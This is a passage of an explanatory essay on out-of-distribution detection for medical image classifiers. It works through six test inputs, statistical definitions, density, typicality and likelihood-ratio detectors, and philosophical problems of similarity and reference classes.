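# When is an input too different? What an out-of-distribution flag should mean in a high-stakes system

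## What an out-of-distribution flag is for, and six inputs to test it on

Out-of-distribution detection is the part of machine learning that deals with inputs unlike the examples a model learned from. It produces a flag, which warns that an input is unfamiliar and that a person should look at it before anyone relies on the model's answer. The field is about ten years old. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, set out the task and a first simple method. They were partly motivated by medical diagnosis, where a model can be confidently wrong on cases it should pass to a doctor. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a self-driving car that alerts the driver and hands back control when it detects a scene unlike any in its training.

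Anyone who designs a flag has to decide which inputs are too different from the training data. This is hard, and researchers have no agreed rule for it. A chest scan from another manufacturer's machine can look the same to a radiologist and still mislead a model. A scan rotated by a few degrees differs from the original in nearly every pixel, but the difference usually matters little.

### Training, and what measured accuracy is worth

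A classifier is a program that assigns each input an answer from a fixed list. To build one for chest scans, developers collect scans that doctors have labelled, for instance as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The program is a long formula with adjustable numbers, often millions of them if it is a neural network. During training, the formula produces an answer for a scan, a loss function converts the gap between that answer and the doctors' label into a penalty, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the penalty. These steps are repeated over the whole collection many times.

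A low penalty on the training scans proves little, because, as MIT's *Introduction* to its machine-learning course warns, a formula can fit the data at hand too closely and then do badly on new cases. Developers therefore keep some labelled scans back and calculate the average penalty on those, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to scan i, yᵢ is the right answer and L is the penalty. A hospital wants to know the expected penalty over all future patients. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that for the average to be a good guide to the expected penalty, there must be enough examples, and they must come from the same probability distribution as the future cases.

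That common source is the training distribution, the idealised source from which developers assume the training examples came. For a model built at one hospital, it would be something like every chest scan the hospital's machines might have produced of the patients it serves. Nobody observes this distribution, only the sample. The MIT notes explain that the assumption of a common source stands in for an answer to the problem of induction, the question of why past data should help predict the future. To call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) is to claim that it did not come from the training distribution, though it is far from clear what that means for a single scan.

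When a model moves to a new hospital, the assumption often fails. *NeuroPlast* describes a chest X-ray model trained on images of children in Guangzhou. It was right on 97.9% of images from that group and on 79.5% of images from a collection gathered in Qatar and Bangladesh. In the second collection, it detected 99.4% of the pneumonias but correctly cleared only 59.4% of the people who had none. Most models lose less than this. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, a systematic review, compared performance on internal and external data in 77 studies and found an average fall of 6%, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

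Averages like these are of limited use to a hospital that has bought one model. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six models that mostly performed well on outside data. One of them, which looks for neck fractures, correctly cleared 94% of uninjured patients in its first test but 70% when tested on an older group. The reviewers rated that study at high risk of bias because of how it selected patients. Often there is no outside figure. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of the studies it covered had tested their models on external data.

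### What a detector adds

An ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on. Its last step, the softmax, converts the network's raw scores into percentages that add up to 100, so one class always ranks highest, often by a wide margin. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and it classified the noise as a digit with an average confidence of 91%.

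A detector is a second procedure that runs alongside the classifier. It computes a score for how unfamiliar an input x is and compares that score with a threshold. *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Hong, Yue and colleagues, 2024) writes the score as s(x) and the threshold as τ. If s(x) is above τ, the system flags the input, meaning it withholds the model's answer or sends the case to a person. Otherwise, the model answers as usual.

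There are several ways to compute the score. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top softmax percentage and treated lower values as more suspicious. This can work despite the noise experiment, because a confidence of 91% can still be lower than what the network gives to real digits. Other methods treat the numbers a network computes internally from an input as coordinates, in what researchers call feature space, and measure how far the input lies from the training examples there. Still others train a separate network to redraw familiar images and treat a poor redrawing as a sign that the image is unfamiliar.

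Choosing the threshold means weighing missed failures against the time people spend reviewing flagged inputs. *SCOUT* (2026) presents a system that finds the tissue on pathology slides and flags some slides for human review. At one setting, it flagged 31.4% of the slides and caught 61.9% of the groups of slides on which the system had failed. Unflagged failures remained in 11 of 113 groups, compared with an average of 16 if the same share had been flagged at random. A stricter setting reduced the number of groups with unflagged failures from 11 to 3, but people then had to review 69% of the groups.

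### Two kinds of shift

When the inputs a model meets stop resembling its training data, researchers speak of distribution shift, and they usually divide it in two.

In covariate shift, the inputs change in appearance or frequency, but the right answer for a given input stays the same. P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not, where X is the input and Y is the right answer. A chest X-ray with poor contrast is an example, since the contrast doesn't affect whether the patient has pneumonia. Acquisition shift, a change in how the data are recorded with the patients unchanged, is normally a kind of covariate shift. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) created such a case for *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks. They trained a model to tell Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing on brain scans, leaving out every scan from one type of machine, and later used those scans as the unfamiliar inputs.

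Semantic shift occurs when the right answer for an input is not one the model can give. In an example from the same benchmark, a model that can answer only "Alzheimer's" or "normal" is shown brain scans with stroke damage. The border between the two kinds of shift is disputed for medical images, but there are clear cases to work with.

### Two numbers for judging a detector

Researchers mostly report two measures of a detector's performance. The first is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen stroke scan a higher score for unfamiliarity than a randomly chosen ordinary brain scan. A perfect detector gets 1, and guessing gets 0.5. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, it makes detectors easy to compare but doesn't show how any of them would behave in a clinic.

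The second measure, FPR@95, does fix a threshold, set so that 95% of familiar scans pass. It is the share of OOD scans that also pass, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which confuses many readers because a false positive in medicine is usually a false alarm. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts familiar images as the positives, so a false positive is an unfamiliar image that the detector lets through.

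Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the softmax method on a network trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. When the unfamiliar inputs were photographs of scenes, they measured an AUROC of 0.95. Gutbrod and colleagues tried the same method on their medical benchmarks, with unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, and got an average AUROC of 0.53 and an FPR@95 of 92%. If a hospital ran that detector on 1,000 familiar scans and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, it would stop 50 of the familiar scans needlessly and only about 80 of the unfamiliar ones.

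Part of the reason is that confidence can rise on unfamiliar images. One of their networks labeled the instruments visible in gallbladder surgery. Its average confidence in the label "grasper" was 79% when it gave that label to familiar images, and 94% when it gave it to images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs, which were not in its training data.

Both measures also depend on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picks. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for its detector on 50 brain scans and 50 unrelated images, which were photographs, X-rays and non-medical images. The paper lists harder cases, such as brain CT or damaged MRI slices, as future work. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, tested detectors on chest X-rays showing lung conditions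 left out of training, and no method did significantly better than guessing. Both results can be sound, but testers define what OOD means when they choose the "OOD images", and the score depends on that definition.

### From scanner to pixels

Two of the six inputs below depend on how a medical image is made. In computed tomography (CT), an X-ray source circles the patient, and sensors on the far side measure how much of each beam gets through. (Engineers also call these sensors the detector, but they are unrelated to software detectors.) A reconstruction algorithm turns these measurements, taken from many angles, into an image of how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays at each point of a cross-section. Post-processing then suppresses noise, sharpens or smooths edges and adjusts the contrast.

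Manufacturers make their own choices at each stage, and hospitals add their own settings. So two machines can produce images of the same lung with slightly different grain and edges throughout, and a radiologist may not notice or care.

Rotating a finished image changes the output of that machinery but not the machinery itself. After a 5-degree turn, the new pixels fall between the old ones, so the software computes each new value as a weighted average of the neighbouring old values, which blurs the image very slightly. In an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the middle of each edge moves by about 22 pixels, while the centre hardly moves. Almost every pixel outside areas of flat background gets a different value. A half turn maps the grid exactly onto itself, so every value stays the same and swaps places with the one opposite it across the centre.

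### The six inputs

Suppose a hospital runs a model that checks chest CT scans for one disease, pneumonia, and answers yes or no. Its developers trained it on scans in the usual orientation, all from one manufacturer's machines. The hospital then gives the model six inputs.

1. A scan rotated by 5 degrees. Patients seldom lie perfectly straight, and most people would let the model answer without a second thought.

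2. The same scan upside down. A radiologist would see the problem at once and turn the image round. The usual intuition is that something has gone wrong in the handling of the file and that the system ought to notice, even though the anatomy is all there. It resembles the inputs that Cao and colleagues call incorrectly prepared, such as blurred images, or side views sent to a model for frontal ones.

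3. A scan from another manufacturer's machine. To the eye it is an ordinary chest scan, so the first intuition is to tolerate it. People who have watched a model move between hospitals tend to be warier, and Cao and colleagues count changes in how the data were acquired among the things a system should reject.

4. A scan showing a disease absent from training. Most people would want a flag here, since the model has had no chance to learn what it is looking at. There is a wrinkle, though. If the patient does not have pneumonia, then "no" is a true answer to the only question the model was built for, and it may still send a sick person home.

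5. A photograph of a cat. Everyone flags the cat. Hong and colleagues would have a system reject non-medical images "without any hesitation", because any answer to them is meaningless.

6. A scan that looks ordinary but that the model misreads. It comes from the right kind of machine and the right kind of patient, and nothing about it seems unfamiliar, so many would say that an OOD flag has no business here. It is also a case in which the patient badly needs a second opinion. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated the prediction of such errors and the detection of OOD inputs as two related problems, and tried the same softmax score on both.

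These intuitions come from several ideas of difference, and the definitions based on them will disagree about the six inputs. An input might count as too different because it is improbable under the training distribution, lies far from the training images, or shows something new. Other definitions depend on whether the model gets the input wrong, whether anyone has tested the model on such cases, or how much harm a mistake would do. In their survey, Yang and colleagues combine two of these ideas when they suggest that detection should pick out the inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". Experiments can show whether the model is able to generalize, but the people who deploy it decide whether they want it to. Yang and colleagues note that in high-risk medical work, those people may want the model to answer only on scans exactly like those it was trained on.

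## Why "not from the training distribution" does not settle the matter

The usual definition of "out-of-distribution" compares two probability distributions. *Explanation Shift* (2023) defines a batch of new inputs as out-of-distribution if it comes from a distribution P(X′) that differs from the training distribution P(X). For the hospital's pneumonia model, P(X) would cover the scans its developers collected, and P(X′) might cover the scans that arrive next month.

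In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) call this definition "difference-in-distribution" and criticise it. They worry that people who use "out-of-distribution" loosely may think they have made progress on OOD data in general when their results hold only in limited cases. The definition is exact, but it is hard for a hospital to apply to real scans.

### Any two sets of scans differ

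No two real sources of scans have exactly the same distribution. January's patients differ from June's, and a technician who positions people slightly higher on the table changes every image a little. Taken literally, "not from the training distribution" describes every scan the model will receive. In practice, people run a statistical test for a difference between distributions, and the result depends heavily on how many scans they have.

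Suppose the average brightness of scans differs between two groups by 0.02 standard deviations, which nobody would notice. With n scans in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations, so the test statistic should be about z = 0.02/√(2/n). With 45,000 scans per group, z is about 3, and most researchers would call that clear evidence of a difference. With 450 per group, the same shift gives a z of about 0.3, and they would report no difference. A test can also miss a large shift if the sample is small. If a new machine shifts brightness by half a standard deviation and the hospital compares ten new scans with ten old ones, z is only about 1.1.

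The hospital could estimate how large the difference is and ignore anything below some tolerance, but to set a sensible tolerance, it has to know how a difference affects the model's answers. It cannot learn that by comparing the two sets of images. Tolerances work well for brightness, but a scan contains hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and someone has to decide which summaries of them to compare and how much change to accept in each. Another manufacturer's machine may barely change any summary that a technician would think to compute and still cause the model to give wrong answers.

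### A single scan has no distribution

The definition also applies to batches, whereas a detector has to score one scan at a time. To say that a scan did not come from the training distribution is to make a claim about its history. We can seldom verify that claim from the pixels, because most sources could have produced almost any image with some probability. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that adding even slight Gaussian noise to a set of images gives every point in pixel space a density above zero. CT sensors are noisy, so on this view even the photograph of the cat has some probability under the training distribution, though an extremely small one.

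One way around this is to treat the familiar inputs as a region and everything outside it as out-of-distribution, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) does. A natural rule is that the region should hold, say, 95% of the probability, but infinitely many regions do, as Le Lan and Dinh note. On an ordinary bell curve, one could keep everything within 1.96 standard deviations of the middle, everything below 1.64 standard deviations above it, or everything except values within 0.06 standard deviations of it. Nearly everyone prefers the first region, but the 95% rule doesn't justify that preference. Whichever region the hospital picks, it will flag one in twenty ordinary scans.

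Another idea is to use the convex hull of the training images, which is the region they surround. It contains every image that is a weighted average of training images. A model interpolates when it predicts inside the hull and extrapolates when it predicts outside it. It seems reasonable to trust a model only when it interpolates.

Images have too many dimensions for new examples to fall reliably inside the hull of the training data, even when they come from the same source. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, each described by 10,000 independent measurements. A new example from the same source has a 99.98% chance of falling between the lowest and highest training values on any one measurement, but only about a 13.5% chance of doing so on all 10,000. It must do so to lie inside the hull, though that alone is not enough. Real pixels are far from independent, so the figure is only an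 illustration, but Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue from theory and experiments that interpolation, where a new example falls inside the hull, almost never happens in datasets with more than about 100 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) makes the same point about new data from an unchanged distribution. In high dimensions, most of the volume lies near the edge, so a new example usually falls outside the hull.

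Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the result changes in a network's last hidden layer, where most test examples do lie inside the hull. He also found that other measures of closeness to the training examples tracked accuracy better than being inside the hull did. So a detector based on the hull would flag nearly every scan if it worked on pixels and pass most of them if it worked on the network's features, but passing would have little to do with whether the network's answers were right.

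### Which training distribution?

Even with a perfect test of whether a scan came from a given distribution, the hospital would have to decide which distribution to test against. Suppose the developers had 10,000 scans. These might be a sample of the hospital's patients, of everyone scanned on one manufacturer's machines, or of the people who fell ill in two particular winters.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A patient's chance of surviving an operation may be 90% among all patients, 80% among smokers and 95% among smokers under forty, and he belongs to all three groups. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, distinguishes a metaphysical problem from an epistemological one. He thinks the metaphysical problem dissolves once we accept that every probability is conditional on something. On this view, a scan has one probability given this hospital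 and another given all hospitals, and there is no further fact about how probable it really is. He concedes that the epistemological problem remains, which for the hospital means that somebody still has to choose which probability to act on. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) argues that this choice, more than any dispute over what probability means, makes it hard to state a probability for a single case.

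The choice changes the result for half of the six inputs:

| Input | This hospital's chest scans, made on the training manufacturer's machines | Correctly prepared chest scans from any hospital and machine | Any file that someone might send to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 5 degrees | inside | inside | inside |
| Upside down | outside | outside | inside, but rare |
| Another manufacturer's machine | outside | inside | inside |
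| Disease absent from training | inside, if patients there can have it | inside | inside |
| Photograph of a cat | outside | outside | inside, but very rare |
| Ordinary scan that the model misreads | inside | inside | inside |

The training scans all came from one manufacturer's machines, so the developers plainly did not sample at random from all hospitals. If half of the world's chest scans came from other manufacturers, the probability that a random sample of 10,000 would include none of them is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. It is harder to tell from the training scans whether their distribution includes something rare. If a lung disease appears in one scan in 20,000, a random sample of 10,000 will miss it about 61% of the time. A scan showing that disease can therefore come from the training distribution even though the training set contains nothing like it.

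The developers also cannot search for the one correct class. An ideal class is one that nobody could divide into groups with different probabilities. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* explains that this must hold for every possible way of dividing the data, so no finite amount of data is enough to find such a class or even to verify one.

The developers can declare a source, such as adult chest CT scans from one manufacturer's machines. Software could then check most of this from the information stored with each scan. This is an improvement, but the software is now sorting scans by the declaration, and the developers need a reason to draw the line at the manufacturer rather than, say, the hospital or the year.

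### Low density as a repair

The most common fix is to estimate how probable such a scan is, rather than ask where it came from. Developers train a generative model, a network that learns the distribution of the training images, and use it to calculate a density p(x) for each new image. If p(x) is below a threshold, the detector flags the image. This works on single inputs, and it picks out one 95% region from the infinitely many possible ones. It also avoids relying on the classifier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier that has learned only to tell familiar classes apart cannot be expected to recognise unfamiliar inputs.

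The first large tests went badly. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, describe an experiment in which Nalisnick and colleagues trained a generative model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. The model assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, ran the same comparison with a more recent kind of model and got an AUROC of 0.105, which means the detector rated a house number as more familiar than an animal or vehicle about nine times in ten. When they trained on house numbers and tested on animals and vehicles, the AUROC was 0.98.

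Zhang and Wischik argue that nobody should have been surprised. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unfamiliar data follow one with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.1. The unfamiliar points are mostly close to 0, where the training density is highest. Their average log density under the training distribution is −0.92, compared with −1.42 for the training data themselves. A detector that flags low values therefore gets the two groups the wrong way round, even though the density is exactly right. Nalisnick and colleagues thought something similar had happened with the house numbers, which have roughly the same average pixel values as the other photographs but vary less.

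This matters for medical images because poor images often vary less than good ones. Bomatter and colleagues altered test photographs in 19 ways and measured how well low density identified the altered ones. The AUROC was 1.00 for added random noise, but only 0.19 for reduced contrast and 0.20 for Gaussian blur, so photographs altered in either of these last two ways usually had higher density than unaltered ones. If scans behave like photographs, a density detector would tend to accept the blurred, washed-out images that Cao and colleagues want a system to reject.

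Researchers disagree about the cause. According to Bomatter and colleagues, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) blamed errors in the estimated densities. If they are right, better generative models should eventually solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh argue that this kind of diagnosis assumes familiar and unfamiliar images cannot overlap at all, which they doubt. They also argue that a density detector can fail even when its densities are perfect.

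### Where the samples are

The narrow bell curve has one dimension. In many dimensions, actual examples can lie much farther from the region of highest density. Suppose a point has 10,000 coordinates, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its squared distance from the centre is the sum of 10,000 squares that average 1 each, so the squared distance is about 10,000 and the distance is about 100. The standard deviation of the distance is only about 0.7, so practically every sample lies between 97 and 103 from the centre, where the density is highest.

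But the density is highest at the centre, where it is e⁵⁰⁰⁰ times higher than at a distance of 100. Samples almost never fall near the centre because there is so little volume there. Volume grows with the 10,000th power of the radius, so a ball of radius 99 has less than 10⁻⁴³ of the volume of a ball of radius 100. Zhang and Wischik warn against confusing "lack of samples" with "low pdf" (probability density function). If the points were images, the centre would be a uniform grey image, which would have the highest probability density but would practically never be sampled.

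Nalisnick and colleagues proposed typicality tests to deal with this. Let H be the average of −log p(x) over the training distribution. A typicality test flags an image when −log p(x) is far from H in either direction, so it catches unusually high densities as well as low ones. The uniform grey image would be flagged. In the experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, switching from low density to typicality raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.105 to 0.79. On photographs of celebrities' faces, the switch lowered the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.42, partly because the faces' densities fell within the range of the familiar photographs. The test also flagged familiar photographs with plain backgrounds, whose densities are unusually high.

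A typicality test reduces an image to one number, and a very strange image can have a typical value. In the 10,000-dimensional example, the point with a first coordinate of 100 and zeros everywhere else is at a typical distance from the centre, so its density is typical too, even though it looks nothing like 10,000 random draws. *Forte* (2024) tries to improve on this by applying typicality to features from trained networks instead of pixels, and reports better results than earlier detectors.

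### The noise test of 2026

Bomatter and colleagues used a different method, which would catch that strange point. Their generative model is a continuous normalising flow, a network that turns random noise into an image through a smooth, reversible transformation. Running the network backwards turns an image into noise. If the network learned a distribution perfectly and the image comes from that distribution, the noise should look like independent draws from a bell curve.

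A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels becomes 3,072 such numbers, which is enough for a statistical test on one image. This is a clever answer to the objection that a single input has no distribution. The method first uses the Anderson–Darling statistic to compare the spread of the numbers with a bell curve. It then checks for regular patterns among them, since independent draws should have none. An image's score is whichever of the two results is more extreme relative to the results for a set of familiar images. Developers can set the rate of false alarms in advance without any unfamiliar images.

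The AUROC was 0.946 for house numbers and 0.671 for faces, both higher than for low density or typicality. On the 19 alterations it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.59 for low density and 0.69 for typicality. Detection was very good for JPEG compression, at 0.97, and much worse for reduced contrast, at 0.60, though a radiologist might well care more about the contrast.

Some of the errors may also be a problem for chest CT. The network had trouble turning large areas of plain background into proper noise, even in familiar photographs, so the method flagged some of those photographs. CT images usually contain a lot of plain black background. Bomatter and colleagues attribute the problem to their network's design and expect that others can fix it, but they did not test the method on medical images.

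They also warn that a tester can easily get a flattering result. Another group had tested a different detector on the animal and vehicle photographs and the faces, which come in different sizes. The AUROC was 0.999 when the testers enlarged the smaller photographs to match the larger ones, but only 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones instead. In the first test, the detector was apparently responding to the blur that enlarging causes.

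### Changing the coordinates

All these methods share a more basic problem because they rely on density. Density is probability per unit of volume, and the volume depends on how we choose to represent the data.

If a number x is drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere, and no value is more unusual than any other. Recording y = x² instead loses no information, since x is the square root of y. The density of y is the density of x divided by the rate at which y changes with x, which is 2x. At x = 0.01, the density of y is 1/0.02, or 50. At x = 0.81, it is 1/1.62, or about 0.62. The densities differ because squaring squeezes small values together and spreads large ones out.

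A detector that flags the 5% of cases with the lowest density would now flag every x above 0.95. If the engineers had recorded (1 − x)² instead, it would flag every x below 0.05. The cases are the same however they are recorded, and in the original recording there was nothing to flag.

Le Lan and Dinh start from the principle that, with unlimited data, a reversible change in how an object is recorded should not affect whether it counts as an anomaly. They then prove that for practically any distribution there is a reversible change of coordinates that makes the density the same everywhere, so neither the low-density rule nor the typicality test can tell points apart. Other changes can give each point any density one chooses. A change can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was. This last result is a problem for methods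 that convert images into a standard bell curve, because two networks could both convert the training distribution perfectly and still flag different images as odd.

Le Lan and Dinh observe that engineers tune cameras and image processing for their own purposes, and that each adjustment acts as a change of coordinates. They accept that no one stores scans in coordinates designed to fool a detector, but the contrast curve that a CT manufacturer applies is similar to the squaring example. It can raise or lower the densities of scans without altering what a radiologist can read from them.

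Another objection is that pixel values are whole numbers, so each possible image has a plain probability that relabelling does not change. This is true, but the probabilities still depend on how finely the engineers divide the scale and which images they count as the same. Le Lan and Dinh still see using these probabilities as an improvement, because someone then has to make those choices openly.

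### A ratio needs an alternative

A detector can score an input x by the likelihood ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), where p_in is the density under the training distribution and p_out is the density under a stated alternative. This ratio does not change under any reversible change of coordinates. A high ratio means that the alternative fits the input better.

Suppose that in the squaring example the alternative source favours large values and has density 2x. At x = 0.81 the ratio is 1.62/1. Squaring divides both densities by 1.62, leaving 1 and about 0.62, so the ratio is still 1.62. The ratio is unchanged at every other point as well.

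The ratio also fits the way people become suspicious. *The highest probability outcome can be out of distribution*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a die loaded to show a six half the time. Twenty sixes in a row is the single most probable sequence of twenty rolls, at about one in a million, yet anyone watching would suspect that the player had switched dice. A die that always shows six would produce the sequence every time, so the ratio is about a million. One suggestion in the discussion is that people call something OOD when it is unlikely enough for another hypothesis to become more probable.

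Zhang and Wischik give a stronger defense of the ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same rate of false alarms catches more inputs from the stated alternative, so the ratio gives the highest possible AUROC. The hospital can also convert the ratio into a probability if it can say how common unfamiliar inputs are. If one scan in 1,000 comes from the alternative source, the chance that a scan with a ratio of 100 came from there is 100/(100 + 999), or about 9%.

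This approach requires an alternative distribution, p_out, which Zhang and Wischik admit is hard to obtain. They show that many existing detectors are in effect ratio tests that use different substitutes for p_out. Some use a large collection of miscellaneous photographs. Others use altered training images that keep the background and lose the content, or a formula based on how well a file compresses. The computer scientist Christopher Bishop noted in 1994 that even the low-density rule is a ratio test, with a constant as the alternative. A constant density over pixel space describes images in which every pixel takes a random value, like the static on an old television. That may be why the low-density rule was so good at detecting added noise and so poor at detecting blur.

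The choice of alternative affects which of the six inputs are flagged. If the hospital uses miscellaneous photographs, the ratio should flag the cat. It probably won't flag the scan from another manufacturer's machine, which looks far more like a chest scan than like a photograph. If the hospital uses other manufacturers' scans, the ratio has a good chance of flagging that scan, but the cat's score becomes one tiny number divided by another and could be high or low.

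Le Lan and Dinh cite a proof that no test can do better than guessing if the alternative is left unspecified. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe the existing theory as highly pessimistic, although detectors work reasonably well in practice. They set out conditions under which detection can be learned. The choice of test images may partly explain the good results. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, complain that researchers test most detectors on a standard set of image collections that differ from the training data in arbitrary ways. The best methods already score almost perfectly on these collections.

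### Four kinds of other distribution

If the alternative has to be stated, names for the possibilities help. Farquhar and Gal propose four terms to replace the single idea of a different distribution: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They also offer a template that researchers can use to describe which shifts their own work covers.

Going by the ordinary meaning of the names, the scan rotated by 5 degrees belongs to a transformed distribution. It is a familiar scan changed by a known operation, which someone could apply to every scan in the training set. A scan from another manufacturer's machine fits better under related distributions. It comes from a separate source similar to the training source, and nobody has a formula for turning one manufacturer's scans into the other's.

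The second placement is debatable. If the same patient were scanned in both machines, the second scan could be described as a transformation of the first by some unknown function, and engineers treat it this way when they imitate a new scanner by adding grain to old scans. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* lists changes in sensor characteristics under covariate shift, where a small rotation would normally go too. Farquhar and Gal's terms at least let us distinguish a rotation from a new scanner, which is useful because developers can generate as many rotated scans as they like for testing but have to collect scans from a new machine.

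The cat fits best in a complement distribution, which is everything the training distribution leaves out. The unfamiliar disease probably does too, if the developers define the training distribution by the diseases they included. An image made by a computer program would be synthetic. The ordinary scan that the model misreads fits none of these categories, because it comes from the training distribution. The upside-down scan and the scan turned by 5 degrees are both transformed, but most people would flag only the upside-down one.

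## Why distance between images does not measure relevance

Both of those scans are copies of one original with the pixels moved, so we could measure how far each copy is from the original and flag the farther one. A hospital could do the same for any new scan by measuring its distance from the nearest training scan. This method works on one scan at a time, without estimating density or making any claim about where the scan came from.

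A common measure of the distance between two images is the root-mean-square (RMS) difference. Software subtracts one image from the other pixel by pixel, squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root. If brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, the distance is 0 between identical images and 1 between an all-black image and an all-white one.

### A striped image

An image of plain stripes can show the problem. If the brightness in column i is 0.5 + 0.4 cos(2πi/8), the pattern repeats every 8 pixels. The values across one repeat are 0.90, 0.78, 0.50, 0.22, 0.10, 0.22, 0.50 and 0.78, with a mean of 0.500.

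Moving the stripes sideways by s pixels gives an RMS difference of (0.8/√2) × sin(πs/8). The difference is about 0.22 for one pixel and about 0.57 for four. A sideways move can't produce a larger difference than this, because at four pixels every bright stripe lies where a dark one was.

A 5-degree rotation moves a point that is 46 pixels from the centre by about 4 pixels (2 × 46 × sin(2.5°)). So 46 pixels above the centre, the rotated stripes are as far out of step with the original stripes as they can be. Over a whole image of 512 by 512 pixels, the RMS difference between the rotated image and the original is about 0.4. A uniform grey image, with no stripes, is only 0.28 from the original.

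Now suppose another manufacturer's machine makes every pixel 5% brighter. The RMS difference is only about 0.03, but the mean pixel value rises from 0.500 to 0.525.

Whether any of this matters depends on the model. A very simple model might compute an image's mean brightness and output "disease" if it is above 0.51. This is oversimplified but has some basis, since pneumonia makes parts of the lung look brighter on CT.

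| Change to the striped image | RMS difference | Mean brightness | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 | no disease |
| Moved 1 pixel | 0.22 | 0.500 | no disease |
| Moved 4 pixels | 0.57 | 0.500 | no disease |
| Brightened by 5% | 0.03 | 0.525 | disease |
| Contrast raised by 10%, same mean | 0.03 | 0.500 | no disease |

One of the smallest changes by this distance is harmful, even though the largest is harmless. A threshold on this distance cannot flag the brightened image without also flagging the moved ones. It also cannot separate the brightened image from the one with more contrast, because their distances are almost the same.

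The distance does guarantee that this model gives the same answer for any image within 0.01 of the original, because the mean of an image cannot change by more than the RMS difference. But moving the stripes by a twentieth of a pixel already produces a difference of 0.01, and a detector with that threshold would flag everything.

Comparing mean brightness instead would work for this model but fail for others. Another model might look only at column 0 and answer "disease" if the brightness there is below 0.5. The original has 0.90 in that column, so the answer is "no disease". Brightening the image raises the value to 0.945 and leaves the answer unchanged, while a four-pixel shift lowers it to 0.10 and reverses the answer. A distance that depends only on the two images is the same whichever model the hospital uses, so it cannot be a good guide for both models.

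### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1970) argued more broadly, in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, that things are similar only in some respect, and that calling them similar without naming the respect is as incomplete as saying that something is "to the left of". Once we name the respect, the word "similar" adds nothing. For example, saying that two scans are similar in having the same mean brightness means only that they have the same mean brightness.

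In one of Goodman's examples, two glasses hold colourless liquids and a third holds a bright red one, so the first two look most alike. The first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water with a drop of vegetable dye. Goodman is thirsty, so the relevant similarity is whether he can drink them, and the first and third are most alike in that respect. The scan from another manufacturer's machine may be like the acid, and the scan turned by 5 degrees may be like the dyed water.

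Goodman also used printed letters as an example. A lower-case *a* can look more like a *d* than like a capital *A*, yet people sorting letters put the *a* with the *A*. He found counterexamples to the suggestion that copies of a letter must share some geometric property. He could say only that all *a*'s are alike in being *a*'s, which he admitted was "hardly electrifying".

His point about prediction bears most directly on OOD detection. Goodman argued that the future will certainly be like the past in some way, so the common claim that a prediction is safe if the future is like the past doesn't tell us which predictions are safe. Whatever the next measurement is, some curve passes through it and all the earlier ones. He suspected that our standards of similarity may come from our practice of prediction rather than guide it. For a hospital, this would mean testing which scans the model stays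 accurate on and then calling those scans similar. A distance chosen this way may conveniently summarize the tests, but it cannot replace them.

### Four images and sixteen predicates

Someone could try to avoid choosing a respect in which to compare images by counting all of them. Two images would then be more similar the more predicates are true of both, where a predicate is anything that is either true or false of an image.

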